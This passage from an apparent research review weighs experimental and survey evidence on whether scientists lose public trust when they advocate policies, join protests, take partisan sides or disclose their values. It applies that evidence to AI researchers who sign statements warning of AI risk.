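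Thürmer and colleagues describe the negative effects of activism as "small but reliable". That fits the first study and the spillover, but a drop of 0.63 standard deviations is medium-sized by the usual conventions. Even so, the arrested scientist's ratings stayed well above the middle of the scale. Only the profile of the scientist who was not arrested mentioned openly answering questions and providing "evidence-based information", so some of the gap in expertise ratings may be due to that praise rather than the arrest.

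Participants' reactions depended much on who they were, as in the Dutch experiment. Among participants who did not call themselves activists, confidence in the findings was 7.79 for the teacher and 5.98 for the arrested scientist. Among self-described activists, it was 8.88 and 8.10, and their trust in the field hardly changed. Left-leaning participants and those who already trusted science also marked the arrested scientist down less.

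Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no such damage. Their 2,856 American participants read a newspaper-style article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In one version only ordinary citizens protested, while in the others an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest or joined it. Participants trusted Fraser about equally whether he endorsed the protest or joined it.

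Nobody rated a Fraser who neither joined nor endorsed the protest, so this comparison cannot show whether endorsing it lowered his ratings. The evidence that joining and endorsing had the same effect is also weak. Dablander and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 1.85, meaning that the data were 1.85 times as probable if the effects were the same as if they differed.

Their evidence about environmental scientists in general is much stronger. All participants answered that question, including those whose article mentioned no protesting scientist, and the Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 38. Republicans showed no sign of a backlash either. This conflicts with the spillover that Thürmer and colleagues found, perhaps because many readers hardly noticed Fraser. When participants summarised how the media had portrayed the protest, only 29% of those who had read about him mentioned a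 scientist's support or participation. Thürmer and colleagues' participants had just read a profile of one scientist and rated that person on a long list of qualities before they rated the field. Headlines about AI letters often name Geoffrey Hinton, which makes him harder to overlook than Fraser was.

An earlier experiment with college students, published by R. S. Friedman in 2024, also found that being arrested did not harm a scientist's credibility. Thürmer and colleagues reused Friedman's description of the arrest, and their participants rated the arrested scientist about as highly as the students had. Thürmer and colleagues conclude that Friedman missed the loss of credibility because the experiment included no comparison with a scientist who was not an activist. However, Dablander and colleagues describe one of Friedman's comparison scientists as a teacher, so the missing comparison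 may not be the whole explanation. The students also leaned left and strongly supported environmental action, and people like that were the most forgiving in Thürmer and colleagues' own study.

### Doubting the danger because of the remedy

A scientist's call for a policy could weaken belief in the danger even if nobody thinks less of the scientist. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this effect in a 2014 paper, *Solution Aversion*. In one of their experiments, Americans read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit in the twenty-first century, and then about a possible remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. Democrats' belief did not depend on the remedy, but people on the left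 reacted in much the same way on another topic. Supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed answer was looser gun laws.

Campbell and Kay argue that people decide the danger is exaggerated because, if it were real, they would have to accept a remedy they hate. A less irrational process could also explain why the policy demand makes the warning less convincing. A Republican might infer from the carbon tax that whoever wrote the text had political aims, and discount the temperature forecast for that reason.

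Someone who dislikes prohibitions might respond to the superintelligence statement by concluding that superintelligence is not very dangerous. Kotcher's, Beall's and van Sebille's teams would not have detected this, because they mainly asked about the scientist rather than the danger. In their first study, Thürmer and colleagues did ask whether people agreed with the scientist and thought the issue was important, and the scientist's activism made no difference to the answers. But the scientists described in that study researched why people recycle or save energy, and readers could agree with them without accepting anything they would hate.

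Dablander and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland in which some scientists' messages in favour of climate policy backfired among Republicans and independents. That result is consistent with solution aversion. Scientists might avoid the backlash by not mentioning a policy, but only among listeners who don't guess it. Anyone who reads that AI could cause extinction can guess that regulation is a likely next step.

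### Why the results differ

Standard deviations make the results easier to compare. The figures for Beall et al. and van Sebille et al. are rough conversions from their published results.

| Experiment | What the scientist did | Comparison | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beall and colleagues | Called for compulsory flu shots | Described the danger | −0.27 (credibility) |
| Beall and colleagues | Called for coastal restrictions | Described the danger | +0.18 (credibility) |
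| Beall and colleagues | Called for solar tax rebates | Described the danger | +0.21 (credibility) |
| Van Sebille and colleagues | Told readers to remove garden tiles | Gave only the facts | +0.18 (credibility) |
| Thürmer and colleagues, first study | Attended rallies | Spoke to the media as a neutral expert | −0.15 (competence) |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second study | Got arrested at a blockade | Taught and answered questions | −0.63 (expertise) |

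Recommending a policy changed scientists' credibility by less than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, and only the arrest had a much larger effect. *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the climate research and concluded that the effects depend on the advocate, the audience, the kind of advocacy and the political setting. Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* adds that the reviewers found no consistent gain or loss in credibility, and that any effects tended to be modest. Several of the reviewers, including Cologna and Dablander, had run studies of this kind themselves.

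Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers compared the scientists. Thürmer and colleagues could detect a gap of 0.15 standard deviations because each participant rated both scientists, which cancels out differences between generous and harsh raters. If half the 491 participants had rated the activist and half the neutral expert, a gap of that size would not have been statistically significant. Most of the other researchers showed each participant only one scientist, so they could easily have missed a loss this small.

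Rating two scientists side by side draws undue attention to the one difference between them, and participants may guess what the researchers are looking for. In ordinary life, people seldom encounter two scientists who differ in little besides whether they attend rallies. The AI debate is a partial exception, since journalists often present a signatory such as Hinton or Bengio alongside a sceptic such as Yann LeCun.

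Listeners' expectations also matter. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Anna Rabinovich, Thomas Morton and Megan Birney, who led some participants to believe that climate scientists mostly aim to inform and others to believe that they mostly aim to persuade. A persuasive message reduced trust among people who expected information. It raised trust among people who expected persuasion, whose trust fell when the message was purely informative. An AI researcher who has often signed demands might therefore lose little by signing another, while one known only for technical papers could surprise people more.

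The Dutch ratings clustered near the top of the scale, as van Sebille and colleagues acknowledge. This mainly hides gains, because a professor who already has the highest rating can score lower but not higher. It could also hide small losses, because admirers might think slightly less of him and still give him the highest rating. The uncontroversial subject is probably a bigger problem, since hardly anyone feels strongly enough about paving to turn against an ecology professor over it.

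In every experiment, participants read one or two short texts and gave their ratings a moment later, whereas the public has seen Hinton and Bengio sign several statements over more than three years. Repeated signing might gradually reduce credibility even if the effect of one signature is too small to detect, or people might get used to it. Van Sebille and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that sustained activism by climate scientists could increase credibility in the long run, but they did not follow their participants over time.

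### What a null result can rule out

A statistically nonsignificant result does not show that advocacy is harmless. With about 206 people reading each of Wilson's posts, the margin of error on the difference between two posts was roughly 0.19 standard deviations. Kotcher and colleagues' null results therefore make a loss of more than about 0.4 standard deviations unlikely, but they do not rule out smaller ones. If advocacy really caused a loss of 0.15 standard deviations, as rallies did in Thürmer and colleagues' first study, an experiment with groups the size of Kotcher's would miss it about two times in three. The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

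Bayes factors are more informative here because they can be evidence of no effect. The factor of 38 that Dablander and colleagues calculated is good evidence that one scientist in one article about a protest did not reduce trust in environmental scientists generally. It does not cover a scientist much more prominent than Fraser, or hundreds of scientists acting together. In 2024, Cologna and colleagues studied scientists' collective advocacy on climate, which is probably closer to an open letter. Dablander and colleagues count that study among those that found no loss of credibility.

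An average effect of zero on trust can also hide losses in one part of the audience and gains in another, and the Dutch results suggest that this happens even when the topic is garden tiles. An unchanged average does little to help a bill if the people who lose trust are the legislators whose votes it needs.

None of these experiments tested reactions to a computer scientist who had signed a call for a pause or a ban, and AI differs from climate change in ways that could affect the results. Wilson could point to measurements of carbon dioxide, while a researcher who warns of extinction from AI has no comparable measurement. Listeners may therefore have to rely more on their opinion of the speaker, and a small loss of perceived objectivity could do more harm. But many people may not yet have a settled view of AI policy, and if so, a demand would be less likely to offend them.

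The kind of demand probably matters most. Asking companies to disconnect dangerous models from the internet seems comparable to asking for limits on coal plants, which did not hurt Wilson's credibility. Asking for a prohibition on superintelligence is harder to classify because the measure is drastic, like compulsory vaccination, but would affect most people no more than restrictions on building by the sea.

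A fairly cheap experiment could settle some of this. One group would read about a computer scientist who had signed the extinction statement, another about the same scientist signing the superintelligence statement, and a third about the scientist signing nothing. The researchers would ask how objective the scientist seemed and how likely participants thought the danger was, along with the usual questions about competence, integrity and goodwill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.15 standard deviations, they would need about 700 people in each group, or 2,100 in all, which is fewer than Dablander and colleagues recruited in four days.

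## Experiments on risk warnings, advisory style and partisan signals

Beall and colleagues compared policy demands with a bare description of the danger, so their experiment could not show whether describing the danger had already reduced the scientist's credibility. The advice that AI researchers should state the risk without demanding a policy assumes that stating it does little damage to their credibility. Other experiments have tested that assumption on topics such as marijuana. They have also tested other signals that could make a scientist look partisan, such as overbearing advice or an open party allegiance.

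### Warnings with no remedy

Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, asked whether people guess a scientist's politics from the danger he describes. In autumn 2015 they gave 808 American adults an extract from a newspaper article by Dr Dave Wilson, the fictional scientist also used in Beall's and Kotcher's experiments. Each version described the dangers of either flu, severe weather, climate change or marijuana, without offering a remedy, and about 200 people read each one. Participants guessed how liberal or conservative Wilson was on a five-point scale and which party he favoured on a seven-point scale, and rated his credibility on an eight-point scale.

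Vraga and colleagues chose marijuana as a danger that mainly worries conservatives and climate change as one that mainly worries liberals. In a pretest, people rated both topics 3.48 out of 5 for controversy, compared with 2.20 for flu and 2.33 for severe weather. The table shows how the topic changed opinions of Wilson. Positive figures for ideology and party mean readers thought him more liberal or more Democratic. The credibility figures exclude any effect of these guesses about his politics.

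| Topic of the warning | Guessed ideology | Guessed party | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana rather than flu | −0.46 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Marijuana rather than severe weather | −0.47 | −1.07 | −0.31 |
| Climate change rather than flu | +0.25 | +0.57 | −0.33 |
| Climate change rather than severe weather | +0.24 | +0.25 (borderline) | −0.08 (not significant) |

Readers guessed in the direction the researchers expected, although they tended to place Wilson near the middle of both scales. He was also less credible on the controversial topics, except when climate change was compared with severe weather. That exception matters because Wilson was a public health expert when he wrote about marijuana or flu and a meteorologist when he wrote about climate change or severe weather, so comparing climate change with flu also compares two professions. When his profession stayed the same, his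 credibility was 0.56 points lower for marijuana than for flu, but almost the same for climate change as for severe weather, though people considered marijuana and climate change equally controversial.

A warning can lower a scientist's credibility even when it contains no demand, but it doesn't always. Wilson lost 0.56 points by writing about marijuana instead of flu, which is more than the 0.38 points he lost in Beall's experiment by calling for compulsory flu shots, the most unpopular recommendation he could make about flu.

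Guesses about Wilson's politics do not explain this loss in the sample as a whole. Perhaps some readers didn't believe marijuana was dangerous and thought less of Wilson for saying it was, much as people in Collins's experiments thought less of a nurse who gave surprising advice.

The guesses about Wilson's politics did affect his credibility among liberals and conservatives separately, but in opposite directions, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Liberals thought the Wilson who warned about marijuana was 1.05 points more conservative than the one who warned about flu. The published figures imply that each of those points lowered his credibility with them by about 0.38 points, for a total loss of 0.40. Conservatives thought he was only 0.43 points more conservative, but each point raised his credibility with them by about 0.51 points, for a total gain of 0.22.

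When Wilson wrote about climate change instead of flu, conservatives thought he was 0.45 points more liberal, which lowered his credibility with them by 0.23 points. Liberals did not find him more credible in return, because they thought he was about as liberal when he wrote about flu. These estimates assume that readers' guesses about his politics affected how credible they found him. The effect could also run the other way, since a liberal who disliked the article on marijuana might have decided that its author must be a conservative.

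Every participant read a warning, so the experiment cannot show what a scientist loses by speaking up instead of keeping quiet. It does suggest that leaving out the remedy will not stop an AI statement from seeming political if listeners already associate the danger with one political side. Surveys would need to establish whether they do. Organisers can't do much about the topic, but they could make the signatories' politics harder to guess by recruiting from the left and the right, as the organisers of the superintelligence statement did. It is only a guess that this would protect the scientists who sign, because Vraga and colleagues tested neither AI warnings nor joint statements.

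### Two ways of giving the same advice

Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, compared two styles scientists can use when recommending a policy. They tested these styles in three German disputes: whether to close schools during the coronavirus pandemic, whether to ban domestic flights to protect the climate, and whether to shoot wolves in residential areas. Nearly 2,000 people took part in each study. Participants gave their own opinions on the dispute, then read a short news item about an invented professor, Justus Schmidt, who took one side or the other. They then rated their trust in him and in his evidence on seven-point scales.

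In the school study, Schmidt was either a child psychiatrist who wanted schools open or an epidemiologist who wanted them closed. Half of the readers read his advice in the epistocratic style, which presents a policy as if scientific findings alone proved it right. In this style, the psychiatrist said that his findings showed closures were "no longer justifiable" and that politicians must now listen to the science. The other readers saw the same findings in a style that Post and Bienzeisler call honest brokering. The psychiatrist said that young people's situation would improve only if schools stayed open, but added that people were still getting infected and that society should openly discuss how to weigh these concerns.

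The table gives the broker's advantage over the epistocrat in points of trust. "Opponents" are people whose prior opinion was one standard deviation from the average, on the side Schmidt argued against, and "supporters" are people equally far from the average on his side. The figures for both groups are rough calculations from the published coefficients.

| Schmidt's advice | Broker's advantage, all readers | Broker's advantage, opponents | Supporters' trust minus opponents' trust |
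|---|---|---|---|
| Open schools | 0.027 (not significant) | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Close schools | 0.147 (p = 0.061) | No reliable difference from other readers | 1.5 |
| Continue flights | 0.443 | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| Ban flights | 0.378 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Shoot wolves | 0.451 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| Protect wolves | 0.374 | 0.58 | 1.2 |

Advisory style clearly mattered in the disputes over flights and wolves, mostly to people who disagreed with the advice. In the school dispute, it made little or no difference to trust in Schmidt overall, but brokering lowered trust in him by about 0.22 points among people who already wanted schools open. They may have wanted a firmer ally. Post and Bienzeisler suspect that a year of heavy news coverage had already settled people's opinions of scientists in that dispute. If they are right, style could matter more for AI wherever people have not yet made up their minds about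 the scientists.

People's existing beliefs mattered more than advisory style in all six cases. When Schmidt wanted schools closed, the gap between supporters and opponents was about ten times the broker's advantage. Brokering had its best result when he wanted flights to continue. In that case, supporters trusted the epistocrat about 1.0 points more than opponents did, but the broker only about 0.3 points more.

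Post and Bienzeisler describe the effects on opponents in the flight and wolf studies as medium-sized, with standardised values for trust in the scientist between 0.51 and 0.76. These values seem too high, because their formula multiplies each gain by the unexplained spread in the ratings before dividing by the total spread, which gives a number close to the original gain in points. Dividing the gains by the total spread alone gives values between about 0.4 and 0.55. These are still larger than the effect of recommending a policy on a scientist's ratings in any of the advocacy experiments, including van Sebille's with the garden tiles.

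Both versions of Schmidt gave a policy conclusion, so the study compares two ways of advising rather than advice with a warning alone. Its broker also differs somewhat from Pielke's honest broker, who would have set out several options, such as smaller classes or opening only primary schools, and left the choice to others. As the broker, Schmidt argued for one policy and admitted that his research could not settle the matter, which makes him an open issue advocate in Pielke's scheme. The epistocrat, who presented a policy as a finding, was close to a stealth advocate. The results therefore support Pielke's call for advocates to be open better than his case for brokering.

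Readers may also have preferred the broker because he was less demanding or less rude. In the headlines, the epistocrat told politicians to stop ignoring studies, while the broker asked for an open discussion. In the wolf study, the broker's advantage depended almost entirely on readers' impression that he wanted society to debate the pros and cons, but his politeness could have contributed to that impression. Without a third, neutral version, nobody can tell whether the broker gained trust or the epistocrat lost it.

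A scientist using the epistocratic style might say of AI, "Our research proves that governments must prohibit superintelligence." An open advocate could instead say, "We think governments should prohibit superintelligence. Our research shows how often current control methods fail, but it can't determine how much risk to accept or what benefits to give up." If the German results carry over, the second wording would reduce trust less among people who oppose a prohibition, though most of them would still trust the signatories less than supporters of a prohibition do. The second wording might also be less persuasive, since Post and Bienzeisler did not ask whether either style changed anyone's mind about the policy.

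### Endorsements and party labels

Trust fell much more when a scientific journal took sides in an election. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). The analysis covered the 3,885 who supported Biden or Donald Trump.

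Learning of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' belief that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and that it was unbiased by 0.63. Biden supporters' belief that it was well informed rose by only 0.11, and their view of its impartiality did not change significantly. In an audience split evenly between the two camps, the average rating for being well informed would fall by about 0.37. The endorsement had almost no offsetting benefit, because it did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of how Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic or use scientific knowledge.

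The loss also affected what people did. Zhang offered participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the new design asked for the *Nature* article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The request rate was lower in the second group even though the Delta variant was spreading and the information could have protected their health.

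Trust in US scientists in general fell much less than trust in *Nature*. Trump supporters rated them 0.130 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.161 lower for being unbiased. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) checked these results for the Institute for Replication in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They reproduced nearly all of Zhang's figures, and further tests supported the large loss of trust in *Nature*. They found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general had fallen. Because they reanalysed the same participants' answers, nobody yet knows whether a new sample would react the same way.

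Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure it had made one. That fits the idea that people were learning something new about the journal, and is further evidence that listeners' expectations matter. Zhang doubts that the loss of trust would spread as much to scientists in general if the publication were less famous, because people may treat *Nature* as representative of science. Some AI researchers, such as Hinton and Bengio, may be famous enough to represent their field in the same way.

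*Nature* endorsed a candidate, which is more partisan than recommending a policy. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) studied the more ordinary political posts of individual academics. Between 2016 and 2022, 44% of 97,737 US academics on Twitter expressed an opinion on at least one of five divisive issues, such as abortion or immigration, compared with 7% of other American users.

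Alabrese and colleagues then showed 1,704 Americans five invented scientists, each with a short biography and a real tweet that either signalled a political position or was neutral. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table compares the ratings with those of the politically neutral scientist.

| Scientist's apparent politics | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
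|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | Similar to neutral | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | Similar to neutral | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

On average, the penalty was larger for scientists with stronger politics. But Democrats did not penalise Democratic scientists, and Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican to a neutral scientist, so people mostly objected to the other side's politics rather than to politics in general. The exception was the strong Republican, whom even Republicans rated lower. Each profile came with a single tweet, so the tweet's content may explain some of that scientist's unpopularity.

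A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same results. The updated paper, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), *Politicized scientists*, reports the same pattern across 4,000 respondents. Rating five scientists in a row may have drawn attention to their politics, but party still mattered in a separate task where each participant saw only one scientist.

That task also separated the effect of a scientist's politics from that of a politically charged topic. Participants read about an economist who had posted either about economic theory or about new research showing that certain policies harm migrants' health. In some versions, the economist's biography included a left-wing hint ("advocate for equality") or a right-wing one ("proud patriot"). Without a hint, Republicans rated the economist who posted about migrants' health 12% less credible than the one who posted about theory, while Democrats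 rated that economist 8.6% more credible. Among Republicans, the left-wing hint lowered credibility by a further 5%, and the right-wing hint raised it by about the same amount. Posting about the research divided participants even without a hint, as the marijuana warning had, and it changed Republicans' ratings more than the hints did.

A party label can also make people pay less attention to a scientist's credentials. In the experiment in *Public perception of scientists*, 1,005 Americans chose between pairs of invented scientists for a local advisory board. Participants who did not see the scientists' party allegiance were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a university scientist than a government one. Employer and field mattered less to participants who saw it. Participants were also less likely to believe that industry scientists cared about the public's interests. Many leading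 AI researchers work for companies, so some people may doubt their goodwill even before these researchers sign a statement on AI risk.

None of the five AI statements published between March 2023 and November 2026 asks anyone to vote for a party, so these results do not imply that signing one will hurt a researcher as much as endorsing a president would. The results do suggest leaving politicians and parties out of the text and avoiding phrases that only one side uses. They also suggest that a researcher's other public statements could matter more than the signature. A signatory whose social media page is full of attacks on Republicans may lose many Republican readers before they reach the AI warning, however careful its wording.

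Expertise may do little to protect trust in scientists who tweet about politics. Alabrese and colleagues found no sign that people were more forgiving when a political tweet's subject matched the scientist's discipline. They also surveyed 128 scientists, who thought it acceptable to express political opinions within their own field but not outside it. On average, these scientists expected political posts to reduce trust by 30%, nearly twice the 16.6% measured in the experiment. AI researchers who keep quiet to protect their reputations may also be overestimating the harm from speaking out.

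### Declaring one's values

Some philosophers recommend that scientists who cannot keep values out of their work should at least disclose them. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the public responds well to such disclosure. Participants saw the final slide of a talk by an invented scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about bisphenol A. Scientists dispute the safety of this chemical, which is used in plastic bottles and food cans. The slide mentioned no values, the importance of economic growth, or the importance of public health. In one experiment, with 494 people, Spence concluded either that the chemical was harmful or that it was not. In the other, with 482 people, he recommended either stronger or weaker regulation.

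Disclosing his values never produced a statistically significant increase in trust in Spence, even among people who shared them. When he interpreted the science, mentioning economic growth lowered trust in him by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale, and mentioning public health lowered it by 0.46. When he recommended a policy, mentioning economic growth lowered trust by 1.05 points, but mentioning public health made no significant difference. People may find values more acceptable in a recommendation than in a statement of fact.

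Spence lost trust even with sympathetic readers if his values matched his conclusion. Among people who cared more about public health than growth, trust in Spence was 0.92 points lower when he said he valued public health and then found the chemical harmful than when he found it harmful without mentioning values. They may have thought he had found what he was looking for. When he said he valued growth and still found the chemical harmful, people who cared more about public health trusted him less, but people who cared more about growth did not. Reaching a conclusion against his apparent interests therefore limited the loss of trust only with part of the audience.

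Spence's conclusions affected trust more than whether he mentioned his values. People trusted him 1.33 points more when he found the chemical harmful than when he found it harmless, and 1.46 points more when he wanted stronger regulation than when he wanted weaker. If the same is true of AI, sceptics who tell the public not to worry could have less credibility than people who warn of disaster. But the finding may not apply to AI, because extinction is harder to imagine than harm from a chemical in food cans.

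Elliott and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between a warning and a demand, though the study was not designed to make one. When Spence disclosed no values, the published equations give him ratings within about 0.2 points of each other whether he found the chemical harmful or called for stronger regulation. The two ratings came from different participants, recruited from the same website on consecutive days. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with Kotcher's finding that most recommendations did Wilson no noticeable harm.

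The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general, and some subgroups had fewer than 100 people. Elliott and colleagues call the results exploratory and say they need replication.

These results create a difficulty for anyone who wants signatories of AI statements to be open about their values. A researcher like Brown, who would warn of any catastrophe with a probability above 1%, helps listeners interpret the warning by revealing that threshold, but might be trusted less for it. The loss of trust could be smaller than Spence's, because a threshold for warning is narrower than a general commitment to public health and does not associate the researcher with a political camp, but nobody in these experiments disclosed such a threshold. Disclosure may be worthwhile even if it does reduce trust, and it would probably be safest to put it next to the demand,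 where people expect values, and to report any experimental results separately.

### Admitting what one does not know

Scientists can also be open about what they do not know. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) define intellectual humility as awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs might be limited or wrong. In one of their five studies, 317 people read an article about Dr Susan Moore, an invented researcher testing treatments for long COVID. A colleague described her either as unafraid to assert what she knew or as unafraid to admit what she did not yet know. A neutral version of the article included neither description.

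On a seven-point scale, trust in Moore averaged 6.43 when she seemed humble, 6.17 in the neutral version and 5.62 when she seemed arrogant. The gain from humility over the neutral version was not statistically significant, but the loss from arrogance was. In a similar study of 369 people, about a psychologist who encouraged conversation across political divides, humility raised trust and arrogance lowered it. In a third, about a climate scientist who recommended eating more plants, 36% of participants asked for information on changing their diet when the scientist seemed humble, compared with 21% when she did not. That study had no neutral version, so arrogance may have reduced requests more than humility increased them.

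These descriptions came from a colleague or a journalist, whereas the signatories of an AI statement have to speak for themselves. The last study is therefore the most relevant. Koetke and colleagues showed 679 people an interview with a scientist who had studied the benefits of taking a break from social media. In three versions, the scientist either showed personal humility (for instance, by sharing credit and being willing to change beliefs), described the limits of the study's methods, or described the limits of its results. In a fourth version, the scientist did none of these things.

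Trust in the scientist was above 6 out of 7 in every version of the interview and did not differ significantly between versions, but belief in the research did. Belief averaged 5.39 in the plain interview and 5.32 when the scientist showed personal humility. It was lower when the scientist described the limits of the methods (5.02) or the limits of the results (4.89), drops of roughly 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations.

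Koetke and colleagues say that these two approaches "backfired", but listeners ought to believe a study a little less when they learn it has weaknesses. They ought to treat warnings of extinction from AI the same way, because there is no agreed method for estimating its probability. A signatory who says so can expect listeners to take the warning less seriously but think no worse of the signatory. Hiding the uncertainty may be more persuasive at first, but the signatory would have more to lose if listeners later found out.

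The October 2026 letter on containing AI models could have been worded more humbly, with little downside, by changing "will" to "may" in its forecast of worse incidents. Its three recommendations would have remained intact. Based on these studies, the change might have made the forecast slightly less alarming, and it would have removed one reason to think the signatories too sure of themselves.

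## Surveys of the public and of scientists

More people want scientists to take part in policymaking than want them to stay out of it, at least when the question doesn't name a particular scientist or policy. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), Cologna, Mede and colleagues gave the same online questionnaire to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Participants rated their agreement with six statements on a five-point scale. Of those surveyed, 21% disagreed that scientists "should be more involved in the policymaking process", and 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies.

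The low rates of objection to advocacy make support for it look broader than it is. About a quarter of participants chose the middle of the scale on questions like these, so probably only about half wanted scientists to advocate specific policies. By comparison, 83% agreed that scientists should communicate about science with the public. But 19% disagreed that scientists should communicate their findings to politicians, nearly as many as objected to advocacy, so support did not drop sharply between informing politicians and advocating policies.

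Trust in scientists averaged 3.62 out of 5, and no country had a low average. People thought better of scientists' competence than of their character: 78% considered them qualified to do important research, while 57% thought most of them honest. Another 11% thought most scientists dishonest, and the rest were in the middle. People who trusted scientists more were more supportive of them engaging in policy, and conservatives were less supportive.

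Cologna and colleagues began by telling participants that scientists were "people who study nature, medicine, physics, economics, history, and psychology", among other things, so few participants would have pictured a computer scientist. In some countries, including Nigeria and India, the questionnaire was in English, which probably overrepresented educated people. Educated people were more favourable to scientists' engagement, so support in those countries may be lower than the figures suggest.

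### Republicans and Democrats

Opinion in the United States is more evenly split. In October 2024, Pew Research Center asked about 4,800 Americans to choose between two statements. Of these, 51% chose "Scientists should take an active role in public policy debates about scientific issues", while 48% said scientists should "focus on establishing sound scientific facts" and stay out of such debates (Pew Research Center, 2024). In *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking*, Tyson and Kennedy (2024) report that 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted an active role, counting people who lean towards each party. Overall support was higher before the pandemic, at 60% in 2019.

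The wording may have lowered support for scientists taking part in policy debates. Few people oppose establishing sound facts, and respondents who wanted scientists both to do that and to speak up about policy had to choose. When Pew asked the other half of its sample whether scientists had too much influence in policy debates, only 34% of Republicans said they did, although 64% of Republicans in the first half had wanted scientists to stay out.

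Many Americans who want scientists to stay out of policy nevertheless trust them. In the same survey, 66% of Republicans were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest, and 64% wanted scientists to stay out of policy. These figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of Republicans must hold both views. The same calculation gives at least 20% of Democrats. A scientist who signs a demand may lose the most trust among these people, because they trust scientists now but don't want them involved in policy.

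When Americans were asked whether scientific experts make better policy decisions on scientific issues than other people, 43% said yes, 46% said neither better nor worse, and 10% said worse. Half thought that scientists judge solely on the facts, and almost as many thought scientists are just as likely to be biased as anyone else. Most of the public therefore seems to agree with the critics that knowing the science doesn't make someone an authority on what to do about it. Some of them must still want scientists in the debate, presumably as one voice among several.

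Confidence in scientists has since held steady. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, found that 77% of Americans had confidence in scientists in October 2025, including 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans. Republicans' confidence fell from 85% to 63% between April 2020 and December 2021 and has changed little since. In most of the 68 countries, however, there was no credible evidence that trust in scientists depended on political orientation.

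### Why wishes and reactions differ

People can think that scientists ought to speak up and still believe them a little less when they do, so what people say they want from scientists is a poor guide to how they will react to one. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, surveyed 884 members of the public in Germany and the United States. Most wanted climate researchers to advocate climate policies and work closely with policymakers, but the same study found that advocacy made a scientist seem less objective.

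Most people in the 2021 poll wanted researchers not to endorse climate protests. However, in the ten-country experiment reported in *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust* (Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald, 2024), participants rated scientists who engaged in public activism as more trustworthy.

One reason for the difference is that a general question leaves respondents to fill in the details. Someone who agrees that scientists should advocate specific policies may be imagining a doctor who wants cleaner air, and may not welcome a computer scientist who wants to ban the chatbot they use at work. A survey could narrow the gap by naming the policy and the kind of scientist, as Cologna and her 68-country team recommend for future studies.

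The general surveys are therefore better evidence about legitimacy than about credibility. They show that a researcher who signs a demand is not breaking a rule that most of the public holds, but they can't show how much credibility the researcher will lose with people who dislike the demand.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

AI researchers start with less public trust than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' ratings of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They put 13 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, to nationally representative panels of roughly 1,500 to 1,700 people. The table gives some of the results, with higher scores more favourable. The last row is liberals' average rating over all 13 questions minus conservatives'.

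| | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Liberals' rating minus conservatives' | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.85 |

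Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' poor ratings mainly to a belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. That was AI scientists' lowest score in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025, however, they trailed scientists in general by more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52). The gap on shared values was also 0.52, while the gap on competence was only 0.26. The public's doubts seem to be at least as much about AI scientists' values and trustworthiness as about the consequences of their work.

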